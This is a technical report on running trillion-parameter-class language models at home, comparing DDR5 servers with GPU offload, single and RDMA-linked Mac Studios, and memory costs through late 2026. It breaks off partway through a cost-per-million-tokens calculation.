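Few hobbyists own a server with 24 channels of the fastest DDR5 memory. Wang and colleagues did not test cheaper machines, but they expect generation to slow down roughly in proportion to memory bandwidth. This is probably a little pessimistic. By their own measurements, the CPU's work on the experts takes about 60 percent of the time, and slower main memory leaves the card's share unchanged. If the bandwidth falls to a fraction *r* of the original, the speed should then be:

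speed = original speed / (0.4 + 0.6/*r*)

Halving the bandwidth would reduce the speed to 62 percent of its original value. The lower figure in each range in the table assumes that speed falls in proportion to bandwidth, and the higher one uses the formula. Both figures assume that the model fits into memory and that the software uses the same share of the bandwidth.

| Main memory | Maximum bandwidth | R1 at 8 bits | R1 at 4 bits |
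|---|---|---|---|
| 24 channels of DDR5-6400 (tested) | 1,229 GB/s | 21.5 | 28 |
| 12 channels of DDR5-6400 | 614 GB/s | 11–13 | 14–18 |
| 12 channels of DDR5-4800 | 461 GB/s | 8–11 | 11–14 |
| 8 channels of DDR4-3200 | 205 GB/s | 4–5 | 5–7 |

An older server would therefore be slower than the machines in the research mostly because it uses an older generation of memory. By the same reasoning, the $2,000 EPYC machine, whose DDR4-2400 memory delivers 154 gigabytes a second, would generate about 3.5 to 5.4 tokens a second with a card added, compared with 3.5 to 4.25 without one.

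Most older processors that use DDR4 lack both AMX and the 16-bit multiplication instruction that Wang and colleagues' 8-bit routine depends on. KTransformers can run without either, but an older server's CPU would not reach the published prompt speeds.

Streaming the model through the card avoids the slow CPU but needs a fast link. Sending R1's experts at 8 bits takes at least 20 seconds on PCIe 4.0, which has half the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0. On PCIe 3.0 it takes 40 seconds, so the transfer alone exceeds the 30-second target. A card with less memory can also delay medium-length prompts, around 16,000 tokens, because it has less room to load parameters ahead of time.

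For someone who already has a suitable DDR5 server, adding one modern card makes sense, mainly for long prompts. A second card is harder to justify for a single user. It speeds up prompt processing by about two thirds, but the CPU still has to read the experts for every token of the answer.

### Moving experts while the model runs

KTransformers and the system by Wang and colleagues both fix in advance which experts the CPU handles during generation. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe systems that make this choice while the model is running.

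*Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao et al., 2026) presents Apex, a system built on KTransformers. Sending an expert to the card takes the same time whether one token uses it or twenty, while the CPU takes longer for each additional token. Apex therefore sends the experts used by the most tokens to the card and leaves the others to the CPU. For each layer, it chooses the number of transfers that minimizes the time until both finish. In one test with a 35-billion-parameter model, the CPU took 3.28 milliseconds and the card 0.46 with no transfers. With four transfers, they took 2.52 and 2.66 milliseconds. With twelve, the card took 4.22 milliseconds and was the bottleneck.

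On three models of 35 to 106 billion parameters, Apex was on average about 31 percent faster than the best alternative, both at processing prompts and at generating text. The gain is likely to be smaller for a single user running R1. When the machine generates one answer at a time, each selected expert processes one token, so none is busier than the rest. Apex also benefits from keeping often-used experts on the graphics card. In the test with the smallest model, the card had room for 64 of the 256 experts in each layer, but a card with 16 gigabytes free would hold only about 4 percent of R1's experts at 4.5 bits per weight.

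*APTO* (Zhong, Wang and Chen, 2026) deals with the slowdown when people use their computers for other things while running a model, which rarely happens on laboratory servers. When a PC compiled a program while KTransformers was generating text, each token took 3.64 times as long as usual. The CPU still had to compute its fixed share of the experts but had much less time to do it, and the graphics card sat idle.

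Apto puts each layer's selected experts in a queue. The card takes them from one end and the CPU from the other, so the faster one processes more experts. If they both reach the last expert, both calculate it and Apto uses the first result. Apto generated text on average 3.18 times as fast as KTransformers with compilation running at different intensities, and 1.30 times as fast with nothing else running. Zhong and colleagues switched off KTransformers' expert deferral and limited it to older CPU instructions, which may exaggerate the difference.

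Their largest model had 30 billion parameters. With R1, the card would have to fetch nearly every expert over PCIe, so it could take over less of the CPU's work. The problem applies to any home server, especially one that runs a programming assistant, which compiles and tests code on the same processors that the model needs for its experts.

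## Mac Studios, single and linked

A Mac Studio's GPU shares memory with the CPU, so it can read all of R1 directly instead of over a slow PCIe link. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* compares this design with Nvidia's 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. The largest Mac Studio has sixteen times as much memory as that card but is slower.

Apple has sold two chips with 512 gigabytes of memory. It announced the M3 Ultra in March 2025 (Apple, 2025) and the M5 Ultra in August 2026 (Apple, 2026).

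| | M3 Ultra | M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest memory | 512 GB | 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 819 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| CPU cores | up to 32 | up to 36 |
| GPU cores | up to 80 | up to 80 |
| Matrix units | none | one in each GPU core |
| Peak GPU arithmetic, operations a second | 26 trillion | about 112 trillion |
| Ceiling for R1 at 4.5 bits | 39 tokens/s | 58 tokens/s |

The M5 Ultra's 112 trillion operations are a calculation from Apple's claim of 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's peak.

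The bandwidth comes from using many memory channels at once, as in a server. TechRadar's *Apple charges over 100% more to double Mac Studio M5 Ultra memory* reports that the M5 Ultra has 64 channels, so each delivers about 19 gigabytes a second, half as much as each DDR5-4800 channel in Carrigan's machine. The 256-gigabyte version uses 4-gigabyte memory chips and the 512-gigabyte version uses 8-gigabyte ones. Both have the same bandwidth, so a speed test on the smaller version also applies to the larger one if the model fits in the smaller version's memory.

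An M5 Ultra consists of four pieces of silicon, a first for Apple according to Thurrott's *Apple’s Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max*. Pinggy puts the bandwidth between them at over 4.4 terabytes a second, nearly four times the memory bandwidth, so a Mac owner has none of the NUMA problems of a two-processor server.

The M5 Ultra went on sale in September 2026 with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Buyers could order the 512-gigabyte version from October 28, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) puts the first deliveries in late November to early December. Speeds for R1-sized models on a single M5 Ultra are therefore still estimates, while owners have measured the M3 Ultra many times.

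### The macOS limit on GPU memory

By default, macOS lets the GPU use only about three quarters of the memory. On a 512-gigabyte Mac, the limit is 384 gigabytes, or 412 billion bytes. R1's file, at 404 billion bytes, would barely fit and leave 8 billion bytes for the KV cache. A 4-bit GLM-5.2, at 418 billion bytes, would not load.

An owner can raise the limit with one command in the Terminal, macOS's text console:

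`sudo sysctl iogpu.wired_limit_mb=483328`

The number is in megabytes, with 1,024 to the gigabyte, so this example sets the limit to 472 gigabytes. OSXDaily's *How to Increase VRAM Allocation on Apple Silicon Mac* says the change takes effect right away. It lasts until the next restart, and setting the value to 0 restores the default. Pinggy advises leaving 32 to 64 gigabytes for macOS. The 472-gigabyte setting allows 507 billion bytes for the model and its cache, enough for Unsloth's 467-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3 with about 40 gigabytes left over.

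The limit protects the rest of the system. Memory that the GPU is using is "wired", which means macOS can't move it to the SSD. When an ordinary program asks for too much memory, macOS closes it. Kartit explains that this safeguard doesn't work for wired memory, so a GPU program that fills it can crash the whole computer. His own Mac crashed because of a bug in Apple's GPU driver that appeared when the memory was full, and he calls the common advice to raise the limit "backwards". But owners have to raise it to use the largest models that the machine can hold.

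The danger also depends on the software. Weinbach (2025), in *A weekend with Apple’s Mac Studio with M3 Ultra*, gives the example of QwQ, a dense 32-billion-parameter model that takes up 19 gigabytes at 4 bits. When llama.cpp loads the model, it reserves space for the longest possible text, which brings the total to about 51 gigabytes. MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, starts at 19 gigabytes and uses more as the text grows. With llama.cpp, an owner whose model is too large usually finds out at the start, while with MLX the Mac may run normally for an hour and then crash in the middle of a long document. Kartit mentions a Mac Studio that crashed this way. MLX can store the cache at 8 bits or cap its size, and either option makes such a crash less likely.

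MLX's documentation describes a second setting that lets a program tell macOS how much memory to keep wired. This amount can't exceed the system's limit, so a program that needs more still depends on the owner to run the command that raises the limit.

### How fast the M3 Ultra runs R1 and GLM

Dave Lee of the YouTube channel Dave2D measured R1 at 17 to 18 tokens a second on an M3 Ultra. TechRadar's *Apple Mac Studio M3 Ultra workstation can run Deepseek R1 671B* reports that he first raised the memory limit to 448 gigabytes. AppleInsider's *Heavily upgraded M3 Ultra Mac Studio is great for AI projects* gives the power use as 160 to 180 watts. The $2,000 EPYC server used 260 watts and ran R1 at a quarter of the speed.

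Weinbach measured 19.7 tokens a second with a 4-bit R1 in MLX. The table compares these and other results with the bandwidth ceiling. It uses 4.82 bits per parameter for R1 in Lee's test and for V3 in llama.cpp, and 4.5 for MLX, which matches the size of the GLM-5.2 file. The QwQ row uses the size Weinbach gives. Exo, the program for linking computers, uses MLX for its calculations.

| Model at 4 bits | Software | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Actual speed | Share of ceiling |
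|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B (dense) | MLX | 19 GB | 43 | 36.9 | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | MLX | 7.3 GB | 113 | 68.4 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Exo | 20.8 GB | 39 | 21.1 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Weinbach) | MLX | 20.8 GB | 39 | 19.7 | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | MLX | 22.5 GB | 36 | 17.7 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Lee) | not stated | 22.3 GB | 37 | 17–18 | 46–49% |
| DeepSeek V3, 8,000-token prompt | llama.cpp | 22.3 GB | 37 | 6.2 | 17% |

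A dense model uses most of the Mac's bandwidth, while the large mixture-of-experts models use about half. Pinggy suggests assuming 60 to 80 percent when estimating speeds, which is too optimistic for the models that need a 512-gigabyte machine. Still, half of the M3 Ultra's 819 gigabytes a second is about 400, more than any of the servers without a graphics card reached with R1. That includes Carrigan's server, which has a higher nominal bandwidth than the M3 Ultra.

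#### llama.cpp and MLX

The last row of the table comes from Hardware Corner, which gave V3 a prompt of 8,001 tokens. llama.cpp took almost 15 minutes to process it, at 9 tokens a second, and then generated the answer at 6.2 tokens a second. Hardware Corner attributes the slow prompt processing partly to the M3 Ultra's lack of matrix units like those in Nvidia's cards, and partly to the use of a mixture-of-experts model. It thinks these models need a larger share of their parameters to process a prompt than to generate an answer.

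Its own figures suggest that the software was the bottleneck. On the same Mac, llama.cpp processed a similar prompt at 91 tokens a second with Command-A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters. That is about 20 trillion operations a second, more than three quarters of the chip's peak. V3 has only 37 billion active parameters, so each token needs a third as many operations, yet llama.cpp processed its tokens at a tenth of the speed, or less than 1 trillion operations a second. Memory bandwidth can't explain this either. Processing the prompt in pieces of 512 tokens would require reading the 404-gigabyte model 16 times, which takes 8 seconds. The chip could therefore have processed the prompt in under a minute, but the version of llama.cpp that Hardware Corner used handled this kind of model badly.

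Hardware Corner cites reports that MLX processes prompts 4 to 5 times as fast with V3, which would shorten the wait to three or four minutes. Pinggy quotes a more recent measurement of 213.6 tokens a second for GLM-5.2 on a 512-gigabyte M3 Ultra, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 37 seconds. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so this speed requires 17 trillion operations a second, or two thirds of the chip's peak.

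Llama.cpp remains useful on a Mac because the first low-precision versions of many models, including GLM-5.3, are available only in its format. If a large model runs at only a few tokens a second in llama.cpp, an MLX version is worth trying before concluding that the Mac is too slow.

#### Longer texts

Speed falls as the text grows. For GLM-5, an earlier version of GLM-5.2, Pinggy reports these ranges at 4 bits on an M3 Ultra:

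| | Fastest | Slowest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing | 187 tokens/s | 77.7 tokens/s | 58% |
| Generation | 16.7 tokens/s | 10.7 tokens/s | 36% |

As prompts get longer, prompt processing slows more than generation does, because attention soon takes more arithmetic than the parameters do. In generation, every token also requires reading a fixed 22 gigabytes of parameters, so attention adds proportionally less time. Most published speeds, including Lee's, come from short questions, so an owner who works with long documents will probably get speeds nearer the slow end of these ranges.

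### What the M5 Ultra changes

Each GPU core of the M5 Ultra contains what Apple calls a Neural Accelerator, a unit that only multiplies matrices. These units speed up prompt processing far more than generation.

Apple's machine-learning researchers measured the difference on two laptops, one with the basic M4 chip and one with the basic M5, which has the new units. They ran six models with a 4,096-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, but generated the following tokens only 19 to 27 percent faster, close to the 28 percent increase in memory bandwidth. The two mixture-of-experts models among the six had similar speedups.

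Apple claims that the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra. With a fourfold gain, GLM-5.2 would process about 850 prompt tokens a second. R1 would process a 60,000-token prompt in a little under 2 minutes, compared with at least 7 minutes on the M3 Ultra. Both estimates assume that the software fully uses the new units.

Pinggy estimates generation speeds by multiplying the M3 Ultra's results by about 1.46, the increase in memory bandwidth, which gives 25 tokens a second for R1 and 26 for GLM-5.2. These are probably upper limits, because the M3 Ultra spends only about half its time on R1 reading parameters at full speed, and the time it loses between reads may not shrink with faster memory. If only the reading got faster, both models would run at about 21 tokens a second, so the true speeds should fall between that figure and Pinggy's estimates.

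#### Tests of the 256-gigabyte version

Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* tested a 256-gigabyte M5 Ultra in November 2026 and compared it with machines built around Nvidia's GB10 chip, which the DGX Spark uses. Each of those machines has 128 gigabytes of memory and less than a quarter of the Mac's bandwidth.

With the dense model Qwen3.8-27B, the Mac finished a set of recorded programming and office tasks in just under half the time that a single GB10 machine needed, and used about 16 percent less energy. The tasks were mostly prompt processing, and both machines ran llama.cpp.

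The results with larger models were mixed. The reviewer had to run a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in llama.cpp on the Mac, and the longest prompts took 10 to 25 minutes. Two linked Nvidia GB10 machines, running a faster program called TensorFold, needed less than 5 minutes. They could also use speculative decoding, but the Mac had no memory left for it. With GLM-5.3-Flash at 4 bits, llama.cpp on the Mac was again slower at processing prompts than the Nvidia pair. The reviewer then tried a version of TensorFold made for Apple's chips, which made generation three times as fast on average and brought prompt processing close to the Nvidia pair's speed.

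As on the M3 Ultra, llama.cpp uses Apple's GPU well with a dense model but poorly with a large mixture-of-experts model, and the new matrix units haven't fixed this. A buyer of the 512-gigabyte version will probably depend even more on how well the software supports a particular model, because the largest models often use new kinds of attention that programmers must first adapt to the Mac.

The M5 Ultra also loads models faster. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* reports an SSD read speed of 11 gigabytes a second, at which the 404-gigabyte R1 file would load in about 37 seconds. The review also notes that Apple announced that the SSD used the new PCIe 6 standard but later withdrew the claim.

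### Two ways to divide a model between Macs

Owners can link several Macs with Thunderbolt cables to run a model too large for one. Speed depends mainly on how the software divides the model.

The easier way is to give each Mac some of the layers. With two Macs and R1's 61 layers, one Mac might hold the first 30 and the other the remaining 31. The first Mac runs its layers and sends the token's state to the second, which runs the rest and produces the next token. That state is only 14 kilobytes, so even a slow connection is good enough. But each Mac waits while the other works, so a single user gets no more speed than from one Mac with enough memory for the whole model.

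llama.cpp divides models in this way. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tried it on up to four M3 Ultras with Qwen3-235B, which is small enough to run on one of them. AppleInsider gives the figures from his charts: 20.4 tokens a second on one Mac, 17.2 on two and 15.2 on four. Each additional Mac made the model slower.

The other way is to give each Mac a slice of every matrix in every layer. The Macs calculate with their slices at the same time, so with two Macs, each reads only half as much data per token. Newer server software divides the work between two processors in the same way. Each slice produces only a partial result, so the Macs have to exchange these results and add them up before any of them can continue. This typically happens twice in each layer, once after the attention calculation and once after the experts, which makes 122 exchanges per token for R1.

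The amount of data is tiny, so the delay of each exchange matters far more than the cable's bandwidth. Geerling gives the delay of an ordinary Thunderbolt connection as 300 microseconds, which adds up to 37 milliseconds over 122 exchanges. A single M3 Ultra takes 47 milliseconds to generate a token with DeepSeek V3.1, which has R1's structure. Two Macs could at best halve this to 24 milliseconds. Adding 37 milliseconds of delays brings the total to 61, which is slower than one Mac. If each exchange takes 50 microseconds, the delays come to 6 milliseconds and the total to 30, a worthwhile gain.

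### How RDMA reduced the delay

Apple made the shorter delay possible in December 2025 with macOS 26.2, which added RDMA (remote direct memory access) over Thunderbolt 5. Previously, two Macs connected by Thunderbolt exchanged data as if over an ordinary network, so every message passed through the operating system's network software and used CPU time. With RDMA, one computer reads or writes the other's memory directly. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, says the feature requires an Apple chip, Thunderbolt 5 and software written specifically to use it. Exo supports RDMA, but llama.cpp did not when Geerling tested it.

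Geerling puts the delay with RDMA at less than 50 microseconds. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, claims that RDMA cuts the delay by 99 percent, which is more than Geerling's figures imply. Weinbach also reports that on four Macs, the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second over the standard connection and at 25 with RDMA.

For safety, macOS leaves RDMA off until the owner enables it in person on each Mac. The owner has to shut down the Mac, hold the power button for ten seconds to start it in recovery mode, open Terminal, enter `rdma_ctl enable` and restart.

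Macs linked by RDMA are fast only because each one calculates with the parameters in its own memory and sends just the results. People often describe them as having one giant pool of memory, which is misleading because the link is much slower than the memory. Geerling gives the real speed of the Thunderbolt connection as 50 to 60 gigabits (about 7 gigabytes) a second, less than a hundredth of the speed at which an M3 Ultra reads its own memory. If a Mac had to fetch half of R1's active parameters from its neighbour for each token, the transfer alone would take 1.5 seconds.

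### The four-Mac tests of December 2025

Apple lent Geerling and Weinbach similar sets of four M3 Ultras, two with 512 gigabytes of memory and two with 256, for a total of 1.5 terabytes per set. Both published their results on December 18, the day Exo 1.0 came out. Apple chose the hardware and the timing, but the reviewers took the measurements themselves.

Geerling ran three models in Exo on different numbers of Macs. The speeds are in tokens a second, and AppleInsider lists them.

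| Model | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

Linking the Macs speeds up V3.1, in contrast to llama.cpp's results with Qwen3-235B, but four Macs are only about 1.5 times as fast as one. Four Macs can together read 3,276 gigabytes a second, which would allow at most 157 tokens a second at 4.5 bits per parameter. They reach 21 percent of that limit, while two Macs reach 35 percent of theirs and one reaches 54 percent.

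The three speeds for V3.1 fit a simple formula, where *n* is the number of Macs:

time per token ≈ 25 milliseconds + 22 milliseconds / *n*

It gives 21.3, 27.8 and 32.8 tokens a second. The part that shrinks is close to the 25 milliseconds one M3 Ultra needs to read the active parameters at full speed. The constant part must come from everything the Macs cannot divide between them, such as starting each calculation on the GPU, waiting at the end of each layer and, with several Macs, exchanging results. Qwen3-235B's speeds give almost the same constant. If the constant stays the same as more Macs are added, no number of M3 Ultras could generate more than 40 tokens a second with V3.1.

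The Macs' power use also suggests that they spend much of their time waiting. Weinbach's four Macs drew less than 450 watts at their peak with Kimi K2 Thinking, or about 110 watts each, while a single M3 Ultra drew 160 to 180 watts with R1. These figures are consistent with a demonstration Apple gave in 2026. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the journalist Jason Snell, whom Apple told that four linked Mac Studios can run from a single standard wall outlet.

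For Kimi K2 Thinking, the main benefit of a second Mac is being able to run the model at all. llama.cpp, which divides the model by layers and doesn't use RDMA, generated 18.5 tokens a second on two Macs, compared with 21.6 for Exo, so an owner with two Macs loses little speed without RDMA. Weinbach's speed with Kimi K2 on four Macs, about 25 tokens a second, is fairly close to Geerling's 28.3.

#### Crashes and cables

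Geerling found the cluster unreliable. He was using prerelease software, and the developers fixed many bugs while he was testing. Exo sometimes failed to load a model, and he was glad to have a script that restarted all four Macs at once. A standard supercomputing benchmark that he ran over Thunderbolt without RDMA crashed the Macs after about a minute. He also somewhat distrusts Exo because its developers disappeared from public view for a while and wrote the new version in private, although they released it as open source.

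Managing several Macs is also more work than managing several Linux servers. Geerling couldn't install a macOS update from the command line of another computer, for example, and had to click through it on each Mac's screen.

Geerling had seen at most four Macs linked with RDMA. He found no Thunderbolt 5 switch to connect them through, so each Mac needs a cable to every other one. Four Macs need six cables, and six would need fifteen. Apple told him that five ports on each Mac support RDMA, enough to connect six Macs, so the limit may not be permanent. By the formula above, six M3 Ultras would run V3.1 at about 35 tokens a second instead of 33, so a larger cluster would be useful mainly for its memory.

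Mixing different Macs is possible but wastes some of the hardware. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, an Apple engineer confirms that a laptop with an M5 Pro chip can work with an M3 Ultra over RDMA. If the software gives each Mac an equal slice of every layer, faster Macs must wait for slower ones, and the Mac with the least memory limits the size of the model. With equal slices, the clusters Apple lent out could hold a model of at most 1 terabyte, because two of the four Macs had only 256 gigabytes of memory.

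#### Prompts and the M5 Ultra

Apple says, based on its own tests, that four M5 Ultras run inference up to 3 times as fast as one. That is about twice the gain that Geerling measured with M3 Ultras. Engadget asked for the machines to check the claim, but Apple declined.

The claim is more plausible for prompt processing than for generation. Processing 512 prompt tokens at once takes the same 122 exchanges between the Macs as processing a single token. Each exchange carries about 7 megabytes and takes about a millisecond, so R1's exchanges add up to 0.13 seconds. The arithmetic for those 512 tokens takes one M3 Ultra at least 1.5 seconds, and four Macs can divide it between them. In generation, a Mac with a faster chip finishes its slice sooner but waits just as long for the others, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Linking four M5 Ultras would therefore probably speed up generation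 less than linking four M3 Ultras does.

Someone who wants to run a model of R1's size on the M5 Ultra can also link two 256-gigabyte Macs, which together cost slightly less than one with 512. Exo would split the 404-gigabyte R1 file between them, and each Mac's 202 gigabytes would fit once the owner has raised the memory limit. TechRadar objects that the two machines do not form a shared pool of 512 gigabytes and recommends such a pair for separate tasks, but Exo doesn't need a shared pool. If the M5 Ultra gains as much from a second machine as the M3 Ultra did, the pair would generate text about 30 percent faster than a single 512-gigabyte Mac. However, the linked system would be more complicated and less reliable.

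### Models above one trillion parameters

In 2026, linked Macs became the usual way to run models of about a trillion parameters on Apple hardware. Pinggy mentions owners who ran Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2 Thinking, on two 512-gigabyte M3 Ultras. If each Mac leaves 40 gigabytes for macOS, two can hold about 1 trillion bytes of parameters and cache, and four can hold twice as much. A single Mac can hold GLM-5.3 or Muse Spark Open only at about 4 bits, but two can hold the complete version of either model.

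DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 862 gigabytes, also fits on two. Pinggy lists Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 for a cluster of up to four Macs, but gives no measured speeds for these three models. The table gives estimated speeds on M3 Ultras. Each estimate adds the constant 25 milliseconds from the V3.1 results to the time the Macs need to read the active parameters, assuming these have the same average precision as the whole file. The measured speeds for Kimi K2 Thinking serve as a check.

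| Model and version | Size | Macs | Read per token | Calculated speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, complete | about 600 GB | 2 | 19 GB | 27 | 21.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, complete | about 600 GB | 4 | 19 GB | 33 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, complete | 862 GB | 2 | 26 GB | 24 | – |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 861 GB | 2 | 32 GB | 22 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 4 bits | 1.3 TB | 4 | 51 GB | 25 | – |
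| Kimi K3, complete | 1.56 TB | 4 | 58 GB | 23 | – |

The calculation is 15 to 27 percent too high for Kimi K2 Thinking, probably because the parameters it uses for every token have a higher precision than the rest. With the same correction, the larger models would run at about 18 to 21 tokens a second. Models with more layers than V3.1 would be slower because they need more exchanges, and so would any model that Exo and MLX do not yet support well.

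These estimates are close to the speed of R1 on one Mac. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token, but four Macs share the work of reading them from memory. M5 Ultras would raise the estimate for the complete K3 by only about 3 tokens a second, because faster memory doesn't shorten the constant delays. They would help much more with K3's prompts. Each prompt token requires about 208 billion operations, and four M3 Ultras can do at most 104 trillion a second, which limits them to 500 prompt tokens a second. Four M5 Ultras could in principle process over 2,000.

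## What the machines cost to buy and run

In early 2025, these machines were a cheap way to get a lot of memory. Carrigan's 768 gigabytes of DDR5 cost about $3,400, or $4.43 a gigabyte, and Apple charged $9,499 for a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes. ServeTheHome's *New 512GB Unified Memory Apple Mac Studio is the Local AI Play* compared the Mac with Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, a professional graphics card that cost $8,999 with 48 gigabytes. Memory prices then rose sharply, and in late 2026 a 512-gigabyte Mac costs $22,299 and Carrigan's server would probably cost about $25,000.

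### Server memory

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with the manufacturers every quarter. The table shows the contract price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module. The 2025 prices come from Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker January 2026* (2026) and the price for early 2026 from Counterpoint Research (2026). An asterisk marks a price calculated from TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary memory. TrendForce expected prices to rise 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, 2026), 13 to 18 percent in the third (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026), and 10 to 15 percent in the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026).

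| Quarter | 64 GB module | 768 GB (12 modules) |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $255 | $3,060 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $450 | $5,400 |
| First, 2026 | $927 | $11,100 |
| Second, 2026 | $1,465–1,510* | $17,600–18,100* |
| Third, 2026 | $1,655–1,785* | $19,900–21,400* |
| Fourth, 2026 | $1,820–2,050* | $21,800–24,600* |

The calculated prices are rough because TrendForce's forecasts cover all ordinary memory, not just server modules. In April, Counterpoint expected the module to cost no more than $1,500 in the third quarter.

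Hobbyists can't buy at contract prices and may pay much more. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) put the February spot price, for immediate delivery, at $2,200 to $2,500 per module, compared with a contract price of $820 to $950. At the spot price, 768 gigabytes would have cost $26,400 to $30,000. Retail prices can be far lower than the spot price. AllMind AI's *4 TB RDIMM DDR5 Memory Kit Arrives at Eye-Watering $70,000+ Price Tag*, an undated and apparently machine-written summary, mentions a 768-gigabyte kit at $9,344. The same seller's 64-gigabyte modules cost $962 each, close to the contract price in early 2026, so the listing probably dates from then. The kit has 16 modules, so it would leave eight of the 24 memory channels on Carrigan's board empty.

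Carrigan's other parts cost about $2,600. If their prices haven't changed, the machine would cost about $12,000 with the retail kit and $24,000 to $27,000 at the contract prices calculated for the end of 2026.

The cheaper EPYC machine used 512 gigabytes of older DDR4 memory, which cost $400 in January 2025. This was a good price even then. In the same month, a participant in the FreeBSD forum thread *RAMageddon!!* paid the equivalent of $163 for 128 gigabytes. At that rate, 512 gigabytes would have cost about $650.

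DDR4 has also become more expensive because manufacturers are ending its production. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* reported at the end of 2025 that DDR4's spot price was rising faster than DDR5's. Used modules are still cheaper, according to PC Server and Parts' *Refurbished DDR4 Server Memory*, though the company sells them.

The $2,000 machine would cost more now, but how much more depends on how far the price of its DDR4 server memory has risen. Resell Calendar's *The RAM Price Crisis is Getting Worse* lists increases of 140 to 167 percent for consumer DDR4 between May and December 2025. If the server memory rose as much, it would have cost about $1,000 at the end of that year, and the whole machine $2,500 to $2,600. If it has kept pace with DDR5 server modules since mid-2025, it now costs seven to eight times as much, and the machine $4,400 to $4,700. Both estimates assume the processor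 still costs $650. Vibrant, a company that deals in used servers, claims in *Your Retired Servers Appreciated* that the memory shortage has raised their resale value, so buying a complete used server may not be any cheaper.

### The Mac Studio

Apple kept its 2025 prices for about a year. In March 2026 it withdrew the 512-gigabyte option and raised the price of the 256-gigabyte upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. By May it had withdrawn that option too and sold the M3 Ultra only with 96 gigabytes. TechRadar reports that Apple raised the price of the 96-gigabyte version by $1,300 to $5,299 in late June.

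The M5 Ultra brought back the larger options at much higher prices. According to Engadget, the 256-gigabyte version with a 2-terabyte SSD costs $11,299, compared with $7,499 for the equivalent M3 Ultra. The 512-gigabyte version followed on October 28. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) puts the memory upgrade alone at $15,500.

Going from 96 to 512 gigabytes of memory cost $9.62 a gigabyte on the M3 Ultra and costs $37.26 on the M5 Ultra. The last 256 gigabytes are the most expensive, at about $45 a gigabyte, compared with $25 for the previous 160. This is why two 256-gigabyte Macs cost less than one with 512, as Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*. With the same processor and 1-terabyte SSDs, the pair costs $21,598, or $701 less.

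In early 2025, Apple's memory cost more than twice as much per gigabyte as Carrigan's server memory. In late 2026, server memory costs an estimated $28 to $32 a gigabyte on contract, and its spot price was already $34 to $39 in February. A 512-gigabyte Mac is therefore probably no more expensive now than a new server like Carrigan's, although the server has 50% more memory.

### Why memory became scarce

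AI data centres compete with other buyers for memory from the same factories. The three leading manufacturers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, have acknowledged that this demand caused the shortage of standard DDR5, according to AMD's *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026*. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Vibrant says takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. Data centres also need large amounts of the ordinary server memory that hobbyists buy. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers were moving their most advanced production to HBM and server memory while US cloud companies brought their orders forward.

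The cloud companies can afford the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates memory and flash storage at 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

Memory prices are unlikely to fall soon, so a buyer who waits a few months will probably pay more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent by the end of the year. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, expects the supply of server modules to grow by only 15 to 20 percent in 2027, more slowly than sales of server processors. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of the year, but PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'* reports that the firm doesn't expect the shortage to end before the second half.

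### Cost per million tokens

A machine costs least per token if it never stops writing. Suppose that Carrigan's server runs without pause for three years at 7 tokens a second and is worth nothing afterwards:

3 years × 365 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 94.6 million seconds  
94.6 million seconds × 7 tokens a second ≈ 662 million tokens  
$6,000 / 662 ≈ $9.06 per million tokens

The server uses about 400 watts. At an assumed electricity price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour:

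1 million tokens / 7 tokens a second ≈ 142,900 seconds ≈ 39.7 hours  
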